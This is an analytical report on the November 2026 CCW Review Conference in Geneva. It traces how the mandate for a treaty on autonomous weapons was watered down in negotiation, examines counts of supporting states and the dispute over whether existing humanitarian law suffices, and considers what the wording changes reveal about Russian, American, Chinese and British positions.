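The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and immediately stalled because Russia objected to the arrangements for observers (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding sixth protocol to the CCW by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year.

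Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracked how the proposal's wording changed over the week. The proposal had a clear majority at first. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" was offered as a replacement for "negotiate". Under another sentence, the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

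On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the protocol in stages, accepting first an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements. At around two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

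The talks ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarised Guardian reporting. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

States had already asked the group to "elaborate" measures in 2021, so the verb was less new than the argument over it might suggest. There was slow but real movement in its object, from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than dropping "negotiate", because the first phrase would have committed the group to both tiers.

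### How many states wanted a treaty?

Partway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A state that is open to negotiating may still reject the resulting treaty.

Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm, had reported in September that 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began, and that 76 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of those 76, 70 were among the CCW's 128 members. The organisation wants a treaty, but it explains what it counted, and the Assembly votes also show that the opponents were few.

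The group of states ready to negotiate had also grown, from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later. Part of the growth came from a statement by the African Group in March 2026, which added many states at once. The increase is therefore not evidence that 34 governments separately concluded that autonomous weapons had become more dangerous.

Under the consensus rule, none of these numbers could decide the outcome. Russia did not want the text to become law, but it was helping to write it, and made more interventions at the March session than any other country.

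### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions or prohibitions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. Jurist reports that at the November conference the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

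Nobody in Geneva disputed that the law of war applies, but governments disagree about what it requires of someone who launches a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit. The American delegation acknowledged this in September, when it asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. The request weakens the claim that existing law is already clear, though it does not prove that new law is necessary.

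The states seeking a treaty argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria wanted legal clarity in place of a "myriad of national approaches", and said another round of discussion would not settle anything. Panama thought a group with no mandate to negotiate should meet for at most five days. India argued for going slower, saying that the technology was changing quickly, that countries face different threats, and that rules should not stigmatise a technology with peaceful uses.

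The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and still wanted those rules to preserve meaningful human control. In August, before the September deletions, its president and the UN Secretary-General had called the expert group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In September, Switzerland had told the same governments that it wanted a binding instrument and that "more of the same" would not match the urgency of the issue. As president, Thöni needed an outcome that all 128 members could accept. The description is fair if the alternative was no mandate at all, but the outcome fell short of what Switzerland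 had asked for ten weeks earlier.

Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, had cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere because splitting them between forums might deepen divisions. A separate treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. It might still influence them by making certain weapons harder to justify publicly.

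### Changed minds and changed wording

Much of the change in the text came from bargaining. Russia, Türkiye and Austria all accepted the report, though none appears to have learned anything new about the weapons that week. Russia described its position as "unchanged" four days after accepting the report, which calls for control and human judgment. Türkiye agreed to join the consensus but stated for the record that those words create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Austria accepted a result "quite below our expectations".

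The move from "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment" is mostly the same kind of change. Campaigners accepted substitutes for their phrase as long as the requirements behind it survived. Human Rights Watch said in January 2026 that it cared more about how the text characterised control than about the exact term. By that standard, removing predictability, reliability and the practical guidance from the text was worse than changing the phrase.

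The definition is better evidence that some governments changed their minds. In 2018 China defined autonomous weapons as weapons nobody could stop, and Britain defined them as machines that understood their commander's intent. In 2026 both accepted a description that fits weapons already in service. Britain had withdrawn its old doctrine before the final talks, after years of criticism, which suggests it no longer believed in its earlier definition. China's reasons are less clear. The new definition is open to later revision and can exclude certain types of weapon, so China gave up little by accepting it.

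American views are the hardest to infer from the text. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, repeated the Post's observation that several of the deleted safeguards resemble provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive. A government that objects to a rule in Geneva while applying something similar at home probably objects to being bound by it, not to the safeguard itself. But the directive is under revision. If the new version also drops those provisions, the better explanation will be that American officials no longer think the safeguards are worth their drawbacks.
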